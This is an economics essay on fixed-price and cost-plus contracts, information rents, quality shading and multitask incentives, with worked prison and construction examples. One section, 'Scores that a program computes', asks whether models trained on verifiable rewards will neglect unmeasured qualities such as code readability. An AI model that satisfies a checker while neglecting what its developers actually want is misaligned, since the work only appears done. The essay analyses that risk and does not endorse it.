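# Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts, unmeasured quality, and what they predict for AI trained on verifiable rewards

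## Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts, and quality that cannot be written down

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays a set sum for a specified deliverable, and the contractor keeps any savings and bears any overruns. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the contractor's recorded costs and adds a fee. Governments use both kinds, and mixtures of them, to buy weapons, construction work and public services. The type of contract determines who gains when the work costs less than expected, and therefore how hard the contractor will look for savings. The contractor can save money by organising the work better, but also by cutting quality that the buyer wanted and the contract did not protect.

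Much of the theory dates from the 1980s and 1990s. The Nobel prizes in economics awarded to Jean Tirole in 2014 and to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström in 2016 recognised parts of it. Developers of AI models now face a similar problem, because they train models on scores computed by a program that checks only part of what the developers care about.

### A dollar saved on a prison

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny built a theory of outsourcing around purchases such as a government hiring a private company to run a prison for five years. Suppose (the sums are invented) that the company expects to spend $100 million in that time, and its manager then finds a way to spend one dollar less.

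If a manager saves a dollar under a fixed price of $105 million, the company's profit rises by a dollar. Under a cost-plus contract with a $5 million fee, the reimbursement falls by a dollar and the profit stays at $5 million. The taxpayer gets the whole saving, but the manager has no financial reason to look for it.

Real prison contracts are a little more complicated. In 1990 the government of Nashville and Davidson County, Tennessee, signed a contract under which the Corrections Corporation of America would build a prison and run it for three years, for a fixed construction fee plus a daily rate for prisoners. The company's income from running the prison therefore depended on how many inmates it held, but not on what it spent on them. For any given number of inmates, the company kept whatever it saved, so this counts as a fixed-price contract here.

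### The payment rule

A single formula covers both contracts and everything between them. In the version in ISEG's *Lecture 5*, teaching notes from a Lisbon economics school, the buyer reimburses the contractor's cost C and adds a further payment of a − bC. The contractor therefore receives

C + (a − bC) = a + (1 − b)C,

and since it has spent C, it is left with a profit of a − bC. The number a is a lump sum that the parties agree in advance. The number b is the share of each extra dollar of cost that the contractor bears, and economists call it the power of the incentive scheme. With b = 1 the cost drops out of the payment and the contract is a fixed price. With b = 0 the buyer covers every dollar and a is simply the fee. Values in between give cost-sharing contracts.

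Here are three contracts for the prison, with a set so that all of them cost the government the same if spending comes out at the expected $100 million (figures in millions of dollars):

| Contract | a | b | Government pays if C is 90 / 100 / 110 | Company's profit if C is 90 / 100 / 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 105 | 1 | 105 / 105 / 105 | 15 / 5 / −5 |
| Cost-sharing | 45 | 0.4 | 99 / 105 / 111 | 9 / 5 / 1 |
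| Cost-plus | 5 | 0 | 95 / 105 / 115 | 5 / 5 / 5 |

The lump sum a moves money between the two sides but has no effect on the reward for a saving. Only b does that. If an hour of the manager's work would cut costs by $200, the company gains $200 from that hour under the fixed price, $80 under the cost-sharing contract and nothing under cost-plus. (The letters vary between authors. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Jean Tirole* (2014), writes b for the buyer's share of an overrun, so that b = 1 there means cost-plus.)

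US federal procurement rules cover the same range. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.202-1 Description* (2026), a firm-fixed-price contract gives the contractor "full responsibility for all costs and resulting profit or loss". Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the contractor has only "minimal responsibility for the performance costs". The regulation places several kinds of incentive contract between the two. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole worked out how high b should be in a model where the buyer sees what the contractor spent, but not how efficient the contractor was to begin with or how hard it tried to save.

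### What each side knows, and what it can prove

Economists describe the prison purchase as a relationship between a principal, the government, and an agent, the company that acts on its behalf. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the difficulty is that the principal cannot directly observe what the agent does, and the agent may raise its own payoff in ways that reduce their combined payoff.

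Effort usually means the part of the agent's conduct that the principal wants more of and the agent wants less of. A manager exerts effort by spending three weekends redesigning the guards' shift rota, or by haggling with the food supplier. Those weekends do not appear in the accounts, so even a cost-plus contract does not reimburse them. In the simple model that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents, a manager on a cost-plus contract therefore puts no effort into reducing costs. Real managers presumably have some professional pride, which the model leaves out to isolate the contract's effect.

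Hidden information is a different problem, and it exists before work starts. The company may know that it can recruit guards cheaply in this county, or that the building's old heating system will be expensive, and the government may know neither. When both problems are present, it is hard for the government to tell whether a high bill comes from a difficult prison or an idle manager, because it sees only the total.

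Something is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if an outsider such as a court can establish it, so that payment can depend on it. The Nashville contract kept three government employees permanently on the premises, one of them a contract monitor. Suppose that such a monitor walks the wings every day and notices that the guards have become rougher and the inmates more frightened. The company's manager very likely knows this too. A judge who arrives two years later can count the guards on a shift from the payroll and add up training hours from a log, but would find it much harder to establish that the guards had become rougher and to deduct an amount from an invoice for it.

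Likewise, a buyer can reimburse costs only if the contractor's books will stand up to an audit. Hart and his coauthors assume that both sides can see the manager's costs but no court can verify them, which rules out any contract that shares costs.

Noncontractible quality is quality that the buyer values but cannot make payment depend on, because it is hard to specify in advance or hard to verify afterwards. Over five years a prison may face a new gang, an epidemic or a heat wave, and the right response to each depends on details that nobody can list when the contract is signed. Hart and colleagues base their model on the premise that there are too many contingencies for the parties to foresee them all and agree on what to do about each. Guards' good judgement about when to use force is hard both to define beforehand and to prove afterwards.

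The right to decide what happens in cases the contract does not cover is called the residual control right. If the contract does not cover whether a prison manager may replace six experienced guards with six cheaper recruits, whoever holds the residual control rights over the prison decides. Normally that is the owner. But the state can own the building and sell the right to operate it for a number of years, and Hart and his coauthors treat the operator as the holder of these rights during that time. Their case against privatising some services depends on who holds these rights.

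### What a fixed price pays for

Controlling costs and performing well are different things, but the official US description of the firm-fixed-price contract groups them together, crediting it with the maximum incentive "to control costs and perform effectively". This slightly encourages readers to mistake a fixed price for payment by results, and to assume that a contractor has every reason to deliver well because it gets its money if it delivers and loses out if it doesn't.

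The incentive to control costs follows directly from b = 1, but the incentive to perform effectively covers only the performance that the contract specifies. If the contract requires three meals a day and the company serves two, the company is in breach and the government can withhold money. If the contract doesn't mention whether guards know the inmates by name, the company earns the same amount whether they do or not. The same paragraph of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets officials combine a firm fixed price with award fees and with separate incentives for performance or delivery, which would be unnecessary if the price already paid for performance in full.

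The dollar that the manager saved might have come from the better shift rota, which leaves nobody worse off, or from hiring a guard with no experience. The two savings look identical in the company's accounts, and under a fixed price the company keeps either one. *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2014), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes the same problem among regulated utilities, which can profit from lowering their operating costs by letting service standards slip instead of by becoming more efficient. Hart and colleagues' model explicitly assumes that the manager can cut costs in a way that lowers quality without breaching the contract, because the contract is too vague to rule the cut out.

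In quality shading, a contractor lowers noncontractible quality without breaking the contract. This requires both a strong reason to save money and a gap in the specification.

If a contract can specify the quality the buyer wants, the supplier's incentive to cut costs does little harm. Hart and his coauthors think weapons procurement comes fairly close to this, since a government can demand that a weapon meet well-specified performance requirements and let the supplier cut costs however it likes. A refuse collection contract may well be vague about the quality of the crew, but they think the damage from hiring worse workers or neglecting the trucks is probably trivial.

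The government can instead leave the gap open and remove the company's reason to save money. Under a cost-plus contract, the company gains nothing by replacing experienced guards with novices, because the government pays the wages either way. This is the traditional argument for weak cost incentives where quality matters and nobody can verify it. But cost-plus only protects quality that requires spending. The government doesn't reimburse the manager's effort, such as talking to the night shift about how they treat people, so a cost-plus prison could easily be well staffed but badly led.

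Unmeasured quality can also suffer when a buyer drops the fixed price and pays for a measured result. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent divides effort between a task that is easy to measure and one that is hard to measure, strong pay for the first draws effort away from the second. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' example, teachers paid by their pupils' standardised test scores have reason to neglect curiosity and independent thinking, which no test measures well. Field experiments cited by the Academy give the prediction some support. In Chinese factories, output rose and quality fell after managers introduced a piece-rate bonus. In another experiment, teachers whose pay depended on test scores spent more time preparing pupils for the test, with little sign that they taught the subject more or better. In these cases, the pay drew the agents' limited effort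 towards what was measured, even though nobody was trying to save money.

### Scores that a program computes

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces. Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to each possible output y. During training the model generates several outputs, each gets a score r, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters w to make outputs with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. In a simple version, each output changes the parameters in proportion to (r − r̄) ∇ log p(y | x), where r̄ is the average score and the second factor is the direction of change in w that makes y more likely. The reward is verifiable when a program, called the checker, computes it from the output, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known one. Suppose the model writes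 eight versions of a function and three pass all the tests. Those three score 1 and the other five score 0, so the average is 0.375. Training then makes each passing version more probable, with weight 0.625, and each failing version less probable, with weight 0.375. Two passing versions get the same weight even if one is clear and the other is too tangled for any programmer to maintain. Like the specification in the prison contract, the tests determine which features of the work affect the payoff, and they leave out readability just as the specification leaves out the guards' manner with inmates.

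The coding task has this gap, but it is much less obvious that the model has anything like a contractor's reason to save money. The prison company hires cheap guards because it keeps what it saves on wages, whereas a model saves no money by writing tangled code. Clear code may be no harder for it to produce, and if clear programs also pass their tests more often, training could improve clarity without anyone asking for it. But the teachers and factory workers didn't keep any savings either, and the quality that nobody measured still suffered. How far do the economics of fixed-price contracts and the record of outsourced prisons, ambulances and care homes predict what happens to the unrewarded qualities of a model trained on verifiable rewards?

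## How strong cost incentives should be: the Laffont–Tirole model

A fixed price gives a contractor the strongest reason to save money, but it can make the government overpay, even when quality isn't a concern. A government that doesn't know whether a job will be cheap or expensive has to offer enough to cover an expensive one, and if the job turns out to be cheap, the contractor keeps the difference. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, worked out how to weigh the savings against that profit. They added quality to their analysis a few years later.

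The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes two papers from 1982 that Laffont and Tirole built on. David Baron and Roger Myerson studied a government that doesn't know a firm's costs, but they assumed the firm could not change those costs, which leaves out overruns and slack management. David Sappington let the firm cut its costs through effort that nobody else sees, but considered only contracts in which payment is a linear function of cost. Laffont and Tirole kept the hidden effort and allowed any contract that used only what the government could observe and that the firm was free to refuse.

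### One job and two kinds of contractor

Suppose that a government wants a new prison wing. (The figures are invented, and sums without a dollar sign are in millions of dollars.) The contractor's cost is

C = θ − e,

where θ is what the wing would cost if the manager made no special effort, and e is the amount that effort saves. For a low-cost contractor θ is 3, and for a high-cost contractor it is 3.5. The contractor knows its own θ before it signs, whereas the government knows only that the odds are even. The audited cost doesn't settle the matter afterwards, since a bill of 2.5 could come from a low-cost contractor that saved 0.5 or from a high-cost contractor that saved 1.

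Effort also has a cost to the manager, which rises faster as savings get harder to find. This cost is ψ(e), taken here to be e²/2, with both e and ψ in millions of dollars. Saving the first $100,000 then costs the manager the equivalent of $5,000, but increasing the saving from $900,000 to $1 million costs another $95,000. The government reimburses C and pays a further amount t, which would be a − bC under the payment rule given earlier. After subtracting the cost of effort, the contractor is left with U = t − ψ(e), and it turns the job down if U is negative.

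Taxes discourage work and trade, so raising a dollar of public money costs society more than a dollar. Call the extra cost λ and set it at 0.3. If the wing is worth S to the public, total welfare is

W = S − (1 + λ)(C + t) + U = S − (1 + λ)(θ − e + ψ(e)) − λU.

The last term is the only reason the government minds the contractor making a profit. A dollar of profit is worth a dollar to the company's owners but cost taxpayers $1.30 to raise, so society loses 30 cents. With λ = 0, the government could pay a generous fixed price without worrying about the contractor's profit. Many people have other reasons to dislike public contractors getting rich. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, found that models which give profits less weight than consumers' gains lead to similar results, so λ can also stand for that dislike.

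If the government knew θ, it would want the effort that maximizes e − ψ(e). At that effort, one more dollar of savings costs the manager exactly a dollar, so ψ′(e) = 1, which here means e = 1. The government could then offer the low-cost contractor a fixed price of 2.5 (a cost of 2 plus 0.5 for the effort) and the high-cost contractor a fixed price of 3. Both would work at the efficient level, and neither would have anything left over.

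### Why the low-cost contractor earns a rent

When the government doesn't know θ, the low-cost contractor will claim to be a high-cost one and take the price of 3. It spends 2, puts in effort worth 0.5 and keeps 0.5.

The government can do a little better by tying the payment to a cost target. It might offer to reimburse the contractor's costs and add 0.5, but only if the actual cost is 2.5. A high-cost contractor must save 1 to reach the target and breaks even, as before. A low-cost contractor has to save only 0.5, which costs its manager 0.125 and leaves a gain of 0.375. That is less than the 0.5 it made under the fixed price, because it no longer gains by cutting its costs further.

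Now let the target require some other effort from the high-cost contractor, e_H, and let Δ be the cost gap between the two kinds. The high-cost contractor breaks even if t_H = ψ(e_H). A low-cost contractor that copies it needs an effort of only e_H − Δ, so it gains

Φ(e_H) = ψ(e_H) − ψ(e_H − Δ).

To stop the copying, the government must let the low-cost contractor earn this much from its own contract. This is the information rent, the profit a contractor earns because the buyer does not know its true costs. With ψ(e) = e²/2, the rent is Δe_H − Δ²/2.

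The low-cost contractor's rent therefore depends on how hard the *high-cost* contractor has to work. The low-cost contractor's manager can meet the high-cost contractor's target with Δ fewer units of effort, and avoiding those units is worth more when the target is demanding. Easing that target lowers the rent.

A high-cost contractor, by contrast, gains nothing by copying a low-cost one, because it would have to reach a cost even further from its own. The government can therefore ask the low-cost contractor for the efficient effort, e_L = 1, without creating a rent for anyone. Economists call this result "no distortion at the top".

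For the high-cost contractor the government has to strike a balance. Let v be the probability that the contractor is low-cost. A little more effort from a high-cost contractor brings a gain of (1 + λ)(1 − ψ′(e_H)) with probability 1 − v, and raises the rent by Φ′(e_H), at a cost of λ per dollar, with probability v. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected cost and rearranging gives the condition in ISEG's notes:

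ψ′(e_H) = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)] · [v/(1 − v)] · Φ′(e_H).

Here ψ′(e_H) is e_H, v/(1 − v) is 1 and Φ′(e_H) is the cost gap of 0.5. So e_H = 1 − (0.3/1.3)(0.5), or about 0.885, and the rent is 0.5 × 0.885 − 0.125, or about 0.317.

The government deliberately lets the high-cost contractor waste some money because doing so reduces the low-cost contractor's rent by much more. Close to the efficient level, a little more effort saves only slightly more than the burden it puts on the manager. When the high-cost contractor's effort is 0.885 instead of the efficient 1, its bill is about $115,000 higher, but its manager is spared effort worth about $109,000, so the net waste is under $7,000. The low-cost contractor's rent falls by about $58,000.

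The table compares several arrangements. Its last column gives the expected loss of welfare compared with a government that knows θ.

| Arrangement | Effort of high-cost contractor | Rent of low-cost contractor | Expected welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed price of 3 for both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Cost target with full effort | 1 | 0.375 | 0.056 |
| Best cost target | 0.885 | 0.317 | 0.052 |
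| Cost-plus for both | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

In this example, lowering e_H from 1 to 0.885 is worth about $4,000, and a simple fixed price does nearly as well. Cost-plus does far worse, because it eliminates the rent by eliminating all effort, including the low-cost contractor's. If four in five contractors are low-cost, the best e_H drops to about 0.54, because the government would pay the rent most of the time. But hidden costs alone justify something close to cost-plus only if low-cost contractors are much more common than high-cost ones, or if the government strongly dislikes profits.

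The government can also avoid paying the rent in a harsher way, by making no offer that a high-cost contractor would accept. The low-cost contractor then can't gain by posing as a high-cost one, so it gets 2.5 and no rent. In the example, this policy is better if the wing is worth less than about 4.00 to the public. But a wing worth 3.95 would then go unbuilt whenever the contractor was high-cost, even though with full information it would be worth building, at a cost to society of 3.90.

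### How the menu sorts them

The government doesn't have to ask the contractor what its costs are. It can put two contracts on the table:

- a fixed price of 2.817;
- reimbursement of cost plus a fee of 0.391, provided that the cost is no higher than 2.615.

A low-cost contractor that takes the fixed price spends 2, puts in effort that costs it 0.5, and has 0.317 left. If it takes the cost target, it needs to save only 0.385, at an effort cost of 0.074, and it again has 0.317 left from the fee. It is indifferent between the two, and one more dollar on the fixed price would make it prefer that contract. A high-cost contractor would lose 0.183 on the fixed price even with its best effort, but it breaks even on the cost target. So each contractor picks the contract meant for it, which reveals its type.

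The cut-off in the cost target matters. If the government replaced it with ordinary cost-sharing at b = 0.885, the high-cost contractor would behave just as before, but a low-cost contractor that took this contract would continue saving well past 2.615 and keep 88.5 cents of every dollar saved. The government would have to leave the low-cost contractor a rent of 0.442 to keep it on the fixed-price contract.

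The problem goes away when costs can fall anywhere in a range instead of taking one of two values, because each contractor's closest imitator has almost the same costs and would barely overshoot the target. Under mild conditions on how likely the various costs are, Laffont and Tirole proved that a menu of straight-line contracts, each with its own a and b, then does as well as any other scheme. The contractor with the lowest costs takes a fixed price. The higher a contractor's costs, the lower the power of the contract it chooses, and every contractor except the one with the highest costs earns some rent.

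In his Nobel lecture, *Market Failures and Public Policy*, Tirole (2014) simplifies the menu to a choice between a fixed-price contract and a cost-plus contract. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, William Rogerson showed in 2003 that this two-contract menu secures at least three quarters of the surplus of the full menu if effort costs are quadratic, as they are here, and every cost in the range is equally likely. Formal menus are rare in practice, but Ovaere (2017), in *Cost-Efficiency and Quality Regulation of a Public Utility*, describes one from Britain. In 2005 the operator of the electricity system could choose a cost allowance of £480 million, £500 million or £515 million, each with a different split of savings and overruns. Ordinary bargaining may lead to something similar, since a company that expects low costs will push for a fixed price.

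Sorting also makes it hard to learn from experience what a fixed price achieves. In the example, contractors on the fixed price spend $2 million a wing and those on the cost target spend $2.615 million. Someone who compared the two groups might credit the fixed price with saving $615,000 a wing, but $500,000 of that is the cost gap that was there from the start.

### What else raises or lowers the power

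The distortion comes from the government's ignorance, so reducing that ignorance justifies stronger incentives. A government can compare the contractor with similar firms elsewhere, or hold an auction in which bidders reveal what they know about costs. If either method halved the cost gap to 0.25, the high-cost contractor's optimal effort would rise from 0.885 to 0.942 and the rent would fall from 0.317 to 0.204.

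The menu also depends on the government keeping its word. Once a contractor has chosen the fixed price, the government knows it is low-cost and will be tempted to offer only 2.5 for the next wing, which would leave it no rent. A contractor that expects this will hide its type by picking the cost target the first time, or hold out for a far better price. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Tirole concludes that powerful incentives need an independent regulator who can resist both public anger about high profits and pressure from the company, which gains more from winning over the regulator when the possible rent is larger. He advises governments that can guarantee neither independence nor competition to avoid powerful incentives.

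### Adding quality

The model so far does not include the wing's quality. Laffont and Tirole added noncontractible quality in *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries* (1991) and in chapter 4 of *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993).

In the Laffont–Tirole model, how strong cost incentives should be depends on when customers find out about quality. They can judge a search good, such as a sofa in a showroom, before they buy it, but they learn the quality of an experience good, such as a tin of soup or a removal firm's service, only afterwards. For a search good, sales at a given price are a rough measure of quality, so a regulator can reward the firm for selling more and use the cost-sharing rule to control costs. Current sales of an experience good don't indicate its quality, so the cost-sharing rule is the regulator's only instrument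 and has to encourage both thrift and quality, which conflict. The more the regulator cares about the quality of an experience good, the weaker the cost incentives should be.

A toy example, much simpler than Laffont and Tirole's own model, makes the conflict visible. The government now knows θ and doesn't mind profits, so rents play no part. The contractor chooses effort e and quality q to maximise

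−b(θ − e + q) − e²/2 + gq − q²/2.

Each unit of quality adds one unit to the recorded cost, and the contractor bears a share b of that cost. Providing quality q also puts the contractor to unrecorded trouble of q²/2. The contractor gains g from each unit of quality, for example through the manager's pride in a decent prison. The contractor chooses effort e = b and quality q = g − b, or zero quality if b is larger than g.

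Suppose that the buyer values quality at w per unit. Total surplus is then

wq − (θ − e + q) − e²/2 + gq − q²/2.

If the buyer raises b slightly, effort rises and quality falls by the same small amount. The extra effort is worth 1 − b per unit. A lost unit of quality costs w − 1 + g − q, which equals w − 1 + b, because q = g − b. The two balance when 1 − b = w − 1 + b, so the best power is b = 1 − w/2, as long as the contractor still supplies some quality there. With g = 0.8 and w = 1:

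| Contract | Effort e | Quality q | Surplus before subtracting θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, b = 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Cost-sharing, b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Fixed price, b = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the buyer could set e and q directly, it would choose e = 1 and q = 0.8, for a surplus of 0.82. No value of b comes close to that surplus, because b alone has to control both e and q.

With g = 0.8, a fixed price beats every form of cost-sharing until w, the buyer's concern for quality, reaches about 0.68. The best power then drops from 1 to about 0.66, rather than falling smoothly as the formula 1 − w/2 might suggest. For small w, the buyer gains so little from quality that it does better to give it up and take the full savings. The result also depends on g, the contractor's own concern for quality. With w = 1, cost-sharing is worthwhile only if g is above about 0.71. A contractor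 with g = 0 supplies no quality under any of these contracts, because even cost-plus only removes the penalty for providing quality, and the contractor must still want to provide it.

### Future customers

A firm can also want to keep quality up for commercial reasons. People who have eaten a bad tin of soup buy another brand next time, so poor quality reduces the firm's future sales even though it doesn't affect today's. Laffont and Tirole found that the more weight the firm gives to the future, the stronger the cost incentives the regulator can offer.

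We can adapt the toy example to show this. Let g now be the extra money that a unit of quality brings in from later customers. The contractor behaves as before, but gq drops out of total surplus because it is only a transfer from those customers to the contractor. The same calculation gives a best power of b = 1 − (w − g)/2. For w = 1.5, the best power is 0.75 when g = 1. It returns to 1 when g = 1.5, because later customers then pay the contractor the full value of its quality. The contractor works at full effort and still supplies the efficient amount of quality, q = 0.5.

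This works only if customers notice quality and can go elsewhere. Inmates notice a great deal about their prison but can't move to a better one. The government could go elsewhere at the end of a five-year contract, but a manager who expects to have left by then has little reason to care whether it does.

### When customers can judge before buying

For a search good, the reward for sales gives the firm enough incentive to provide quality. Concern for quality can still affect the power of the cost-sharing rule indirectly, because it may change how many units the regulator wants. According to *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries*, the rule moves towards a fixed price if quantity and quality are net complements and towards cost-plus if they are net substitutes.

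The reason is that a saving on each unit is worth more when there are more units. In the version of the model that Alberto Iozzi teaches in *Law & Economics*, effort lowers the cost of each unit by e, so the efficient effort satisfies ψ′(e) = Q, where Q is the number of units. In the two-contractor example, the high-cost contractor's best power then becomes 1 − 0.115/Q, which is 0.885 for one unit, as before, and 0.942 for two. If a railway regulator decides that carriages should be cleaner, and cleaner carriages make it worth running more trains, a saving on each train is worth more and the power should go up. The power should go down if the regulator instead wants roomier seats that mean carrying fewer passengers.

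Regulators who can measure quality can instead pay for it directly. Ovaere collected the terms on which electricity, gas, water and rail companies operate in several countries. In Norway, electricity networks bear 60 per cent of any cost overrun and 60 per cent of the estimated harm to customers from power cuts. In Great Britain, the transmission companies bear about half of any overrun but all of the estimated harm, which the regulator puts at £16,000 for each megawatt-hour they fail to deliver.

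Ovaere shows that such a company improves quality until b_q V = b_C C′_q, where V is what customers would pay for a little more quality, C′_q is what that improvement costs, and b_q and b_C are the shares of each that fall on the company. If the shares are equal, as in Norway, the company provides the quality that customers would choose to pay for. With the British shares, it will spend up to about £2 to avoid £1 of harm, so Ovaere's model predicts too much reliability, whereas the usual worry is too little. In the toy example, a buyer who could verify q would pay a fixed price plus 1 for each unit of quality, and would get the full surplus of 0.82.

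### When tasks compete for attention

In these examples, thrift and quality conflict over money. Cutting costs doesn't leave the manager with less energy for anything else, because the terms e²/2 and q²/2 are separate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models the conflict over attention that affected the teachers and factory workers mentioned earlier.

In their version of the teaching example, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, t₂, which nothing measures. The teacher's personal cost is C(t₁, t₂), and the school can pay a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. Even without a bonus for it, the teacher teaches some higher-order thinking, up to the point where more would become a burden.

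Let C₁₂ be how much an extra unit of t₁ raises the burden of a further unit of t₂, and let C₂₂ be how fast that burden grows with t₂. When the bonus leads the teacher to put one more unit of effort into basic skills (t₁), t₂ changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂. If the two kinds of teaching compete, C₁₂ is positive and t₂ falls. If they are complements, meaning that preparing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and t₂ rises, even though the teacher isn't paid for it.

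The best bonus allows for this side effect. Where the teacher doesn't mind risk, it is

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more of each kind of teaching. Suppose that both are worth the same and that each extra unit of basic skills drives out half a unit of thinking. The bonus should then be half of what the basic skills are worth. If each unit brings in an extra half unit of thinking instead, it should be one and a half times what they are worth. (With a risk-averse teacher and a noisy test, the school should shrink the bonus in either case.) The formula can even come out negative, which would mean paying teachers less when scores go up. But any teacher can lower a class's scores without trying, so in practice the school would pay a flat salary.

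Holmström and Milgrom used a stronger version of the argument to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing renovations on time, though delays are common and frustrating, while commercial building contracts often include one. A builder divides attention between speed, which the owner can measure, and things such as courtesy, care over details and helpful advice, which the owner can't. Without a bonus, the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it however the owner asks. If the owner pays anything for speed, every hour spent on details costs the builder money, so the builder attends only to speed. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a job done without care is worthless, so the best bonus is zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Commercial buyers can use a bonus because they buy more standardised work and can specify and check its quality.

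The result is this extreme because the model treats the builder's attention as perfectly interchangeable between the two tasks. Most work isn't like that, and a small bonus for punctuality would hardly make a decent builder stop caring about the skirting boards. But a bonus for one task could plausibly draw some attention away from the other wherever both take up the same hours. Holmström and Milgrom also found a remedy that doesn't involve pay, which is for the employer to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that strong incentives in the first job don't draw effort away from the second.

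It is possible to put the conflict over money and the conflict over attention into a single formula by adding two numbers to the toy example. Let each unit of quality add c to the recorded cost, where c was 1 before. And let effort and quality interfere with each other through an extra burden of k·e·q on the manager, where k is positive if they compete and negative if they help each other (but always between −1 and 1). As long as effort and quality both stay above zero, the contractor now chooses

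q = [g − b(c + k)] / (1 − k²).

A stronger cost incentive lowers quality if c + k is positive and raises it if c + k is negative. Laffont and Tirole worry about quality when c is large. In Holmström and Milgrom's teacher example, c = 0, so the sign of k determines whether quality rises or falls. With g = 0.8, c = 0 and k = 0.5, moving from cost-plus to a fixed price cuts quality from 0.8 to 0.4, even though quality costs no money. With k = −0.5, the same move raises quality from 1.07 to 1.73. If quality does cost money (c = 1) and k is still −0.5, quality falls from 1.07 to 0.4, still above the zero in the original example.

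Ovaere also lets effort reduce the cost of quality, and finds that a stronger cost incentive can then raise or lower quality, though under reasonable assumptions it lowers it. In a prison, k could well have either sign. A manager who walks the wings at night looking for wasted overtime will also see how the guards treat the inmates, but one who spends that time negotiating with the food supplier won't.

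## Unfinished designs, renegotiation and contractors who feel cheated

Most of the contracts on the Laffont–Tirole menu share costs, but people who commission buildings mostly use one of the two extremes. The American Institute of Architects has published standard building contracts since 1914, and Chakravarty and MacLeod (2006), in *Construction Contracts*, list a fixed price and cost-plus as its two main forms of payment. (Cost-plus with a guaranteed maximum is also popular.)

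Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, explained this with a problem the models so far leave out. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the government knows what it wants but not what it should cost. In construction, the buyer often doesn't fully know what it wants either, because the plans are unfinished when work starts.

### When the plans turn out to be wrong

Before hiring a contractor, the buyer decides how much to spend on the design. A government building a prison wing could pay engineers to survey the ground and settle where every pipe goes, or it could provide only a rough sketch. A fuller design covers more of what might happen but costs more, especially for a complex building. The government then picks a contract and work begins. If workers hit an old sewer that the plans don't show, the government and the contractor have to agree on a change.

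Changing the plans is easy under cost-plus. The contractor moves the foundations and sends the bill, and it neither gains nor loses. Under a fixed price, the contractor would have to pay for the move itself, so it asks for more money first. It knows better than the government what the move will cost, and no rival is on site ready to do it for less. Because the contractor bears every dollar of cost, it is careful with money, but it also has a reason to argue whenever the plans change.

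A toy example, again with invented figures in millions of dollars, shows what this does to the buyer's choice. A complete design costs D, and a design that covers a share τ of what might happen costs Dτ². A fixed price brings savings worth 0.5 after allowing for the manager's effort, as it did in the earlier example of the wing. Each time the design falls short, haggling and delay waste 0.8. Under cost-plus there are no savings, but changes are free to agree on, so the government needn't pay for any design in advance. The advantage of the fixed price over cost-plus is then

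0.5 − 0.8(1 − τ) − Dτ².

The best design under a fixed price has τ = 0.4/D, or is complete if D is below 0.4.

| Cost of a complete design | Share covered by the best fixed-price design | Advantage of the fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 50% | −0.10 |

The government switches to cost-plus when D passes about 0.53. The design then drops abruptly from 75 per cent complete to nothing, because a buyer who can easily change its mind later has little reason to plan. Real cost-plus jobs do have drawings, but Bajari and Tadelis's main result follows a similar pattern, in which simple projects get fuller designs and fixed prices, and complex ones get less complete designs and cost-plus. Chakravarty and MacLeod's model also has a jump, where the efficient buyer does no planning in advance and reimburses costs once planning brings too little benefit.

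In a working paper circulated in 2000, Bajari and Tadelis set out when fixed-price and cost-plus contracts beat cost-sharing, which seems the natural compromise between them. In the toy example, the answer depends on how the waste from haggling varies with b, the contractor's share of the cost. Suppose that the government has already paid for a design that covers half of what might happen, and that a change wastes 0.8 as soon as the contractor bears any share of the cost. With b = 0.6, the savings are worth 0.42 and the expected waste is 0.4, which leaves 0.02. A full fixed price leaves 0.1, because the expected waste is the same and the contractor has a stronger incentive to save. But if the waste is proportional to b, then b = 0.6 leaves 0.18 and beats both extremes. The explanation for the extremes therefore requires that even a small stake be enough to cause a costly dispute. That seems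 plausible for a disputed foundation, but less so for a door handle.

### Who has to agree to a change

Bajari and Tadelis take each side's bargaining power as given. Chakravarty and MacLeod object that a contract can alter it. Their example is a homeowner who hires a painter to paint a house bright pink for $5,000. After the painter has bought the paint, the owner discovers that local rules allow only light grey, with a $10,000 fine for breaking them. Without the fine, a pink house would have been worth $8,000 to the owner, and a grey one is worth $7,000. Switching to grey costs the painter $1,000 for new paint but leaves the owner $9,000 better off. If the painter could insist on the job as agreed, he could charge almost anything between $1,000 and $9,000 to switch.

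Standard US building contracts don't let him. The painter must use grey, and the owner must pay for the extra paint. More generally, the contractor decides how to carry out the work, but the owner can demand trivial changes for free, such as moving a wall a few inches to fit a piano. The owner can also order expensive changes but has to cover their cost, which the contractor must prove with records, so each of these changes is in effect a small cost-plus contract inside the fixed-price one.

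This ought to make fixed prices workable for many jobs that Bajari and Tadelis's model would assign to cost-plus. How much friction remains depends on whether the contractor can prove what a change cost. A contractor can easily produce a receipt for grey paint, but will find it harder to show what it cost to have a crew wait two days for redrawn plans.

### What changes cost in California

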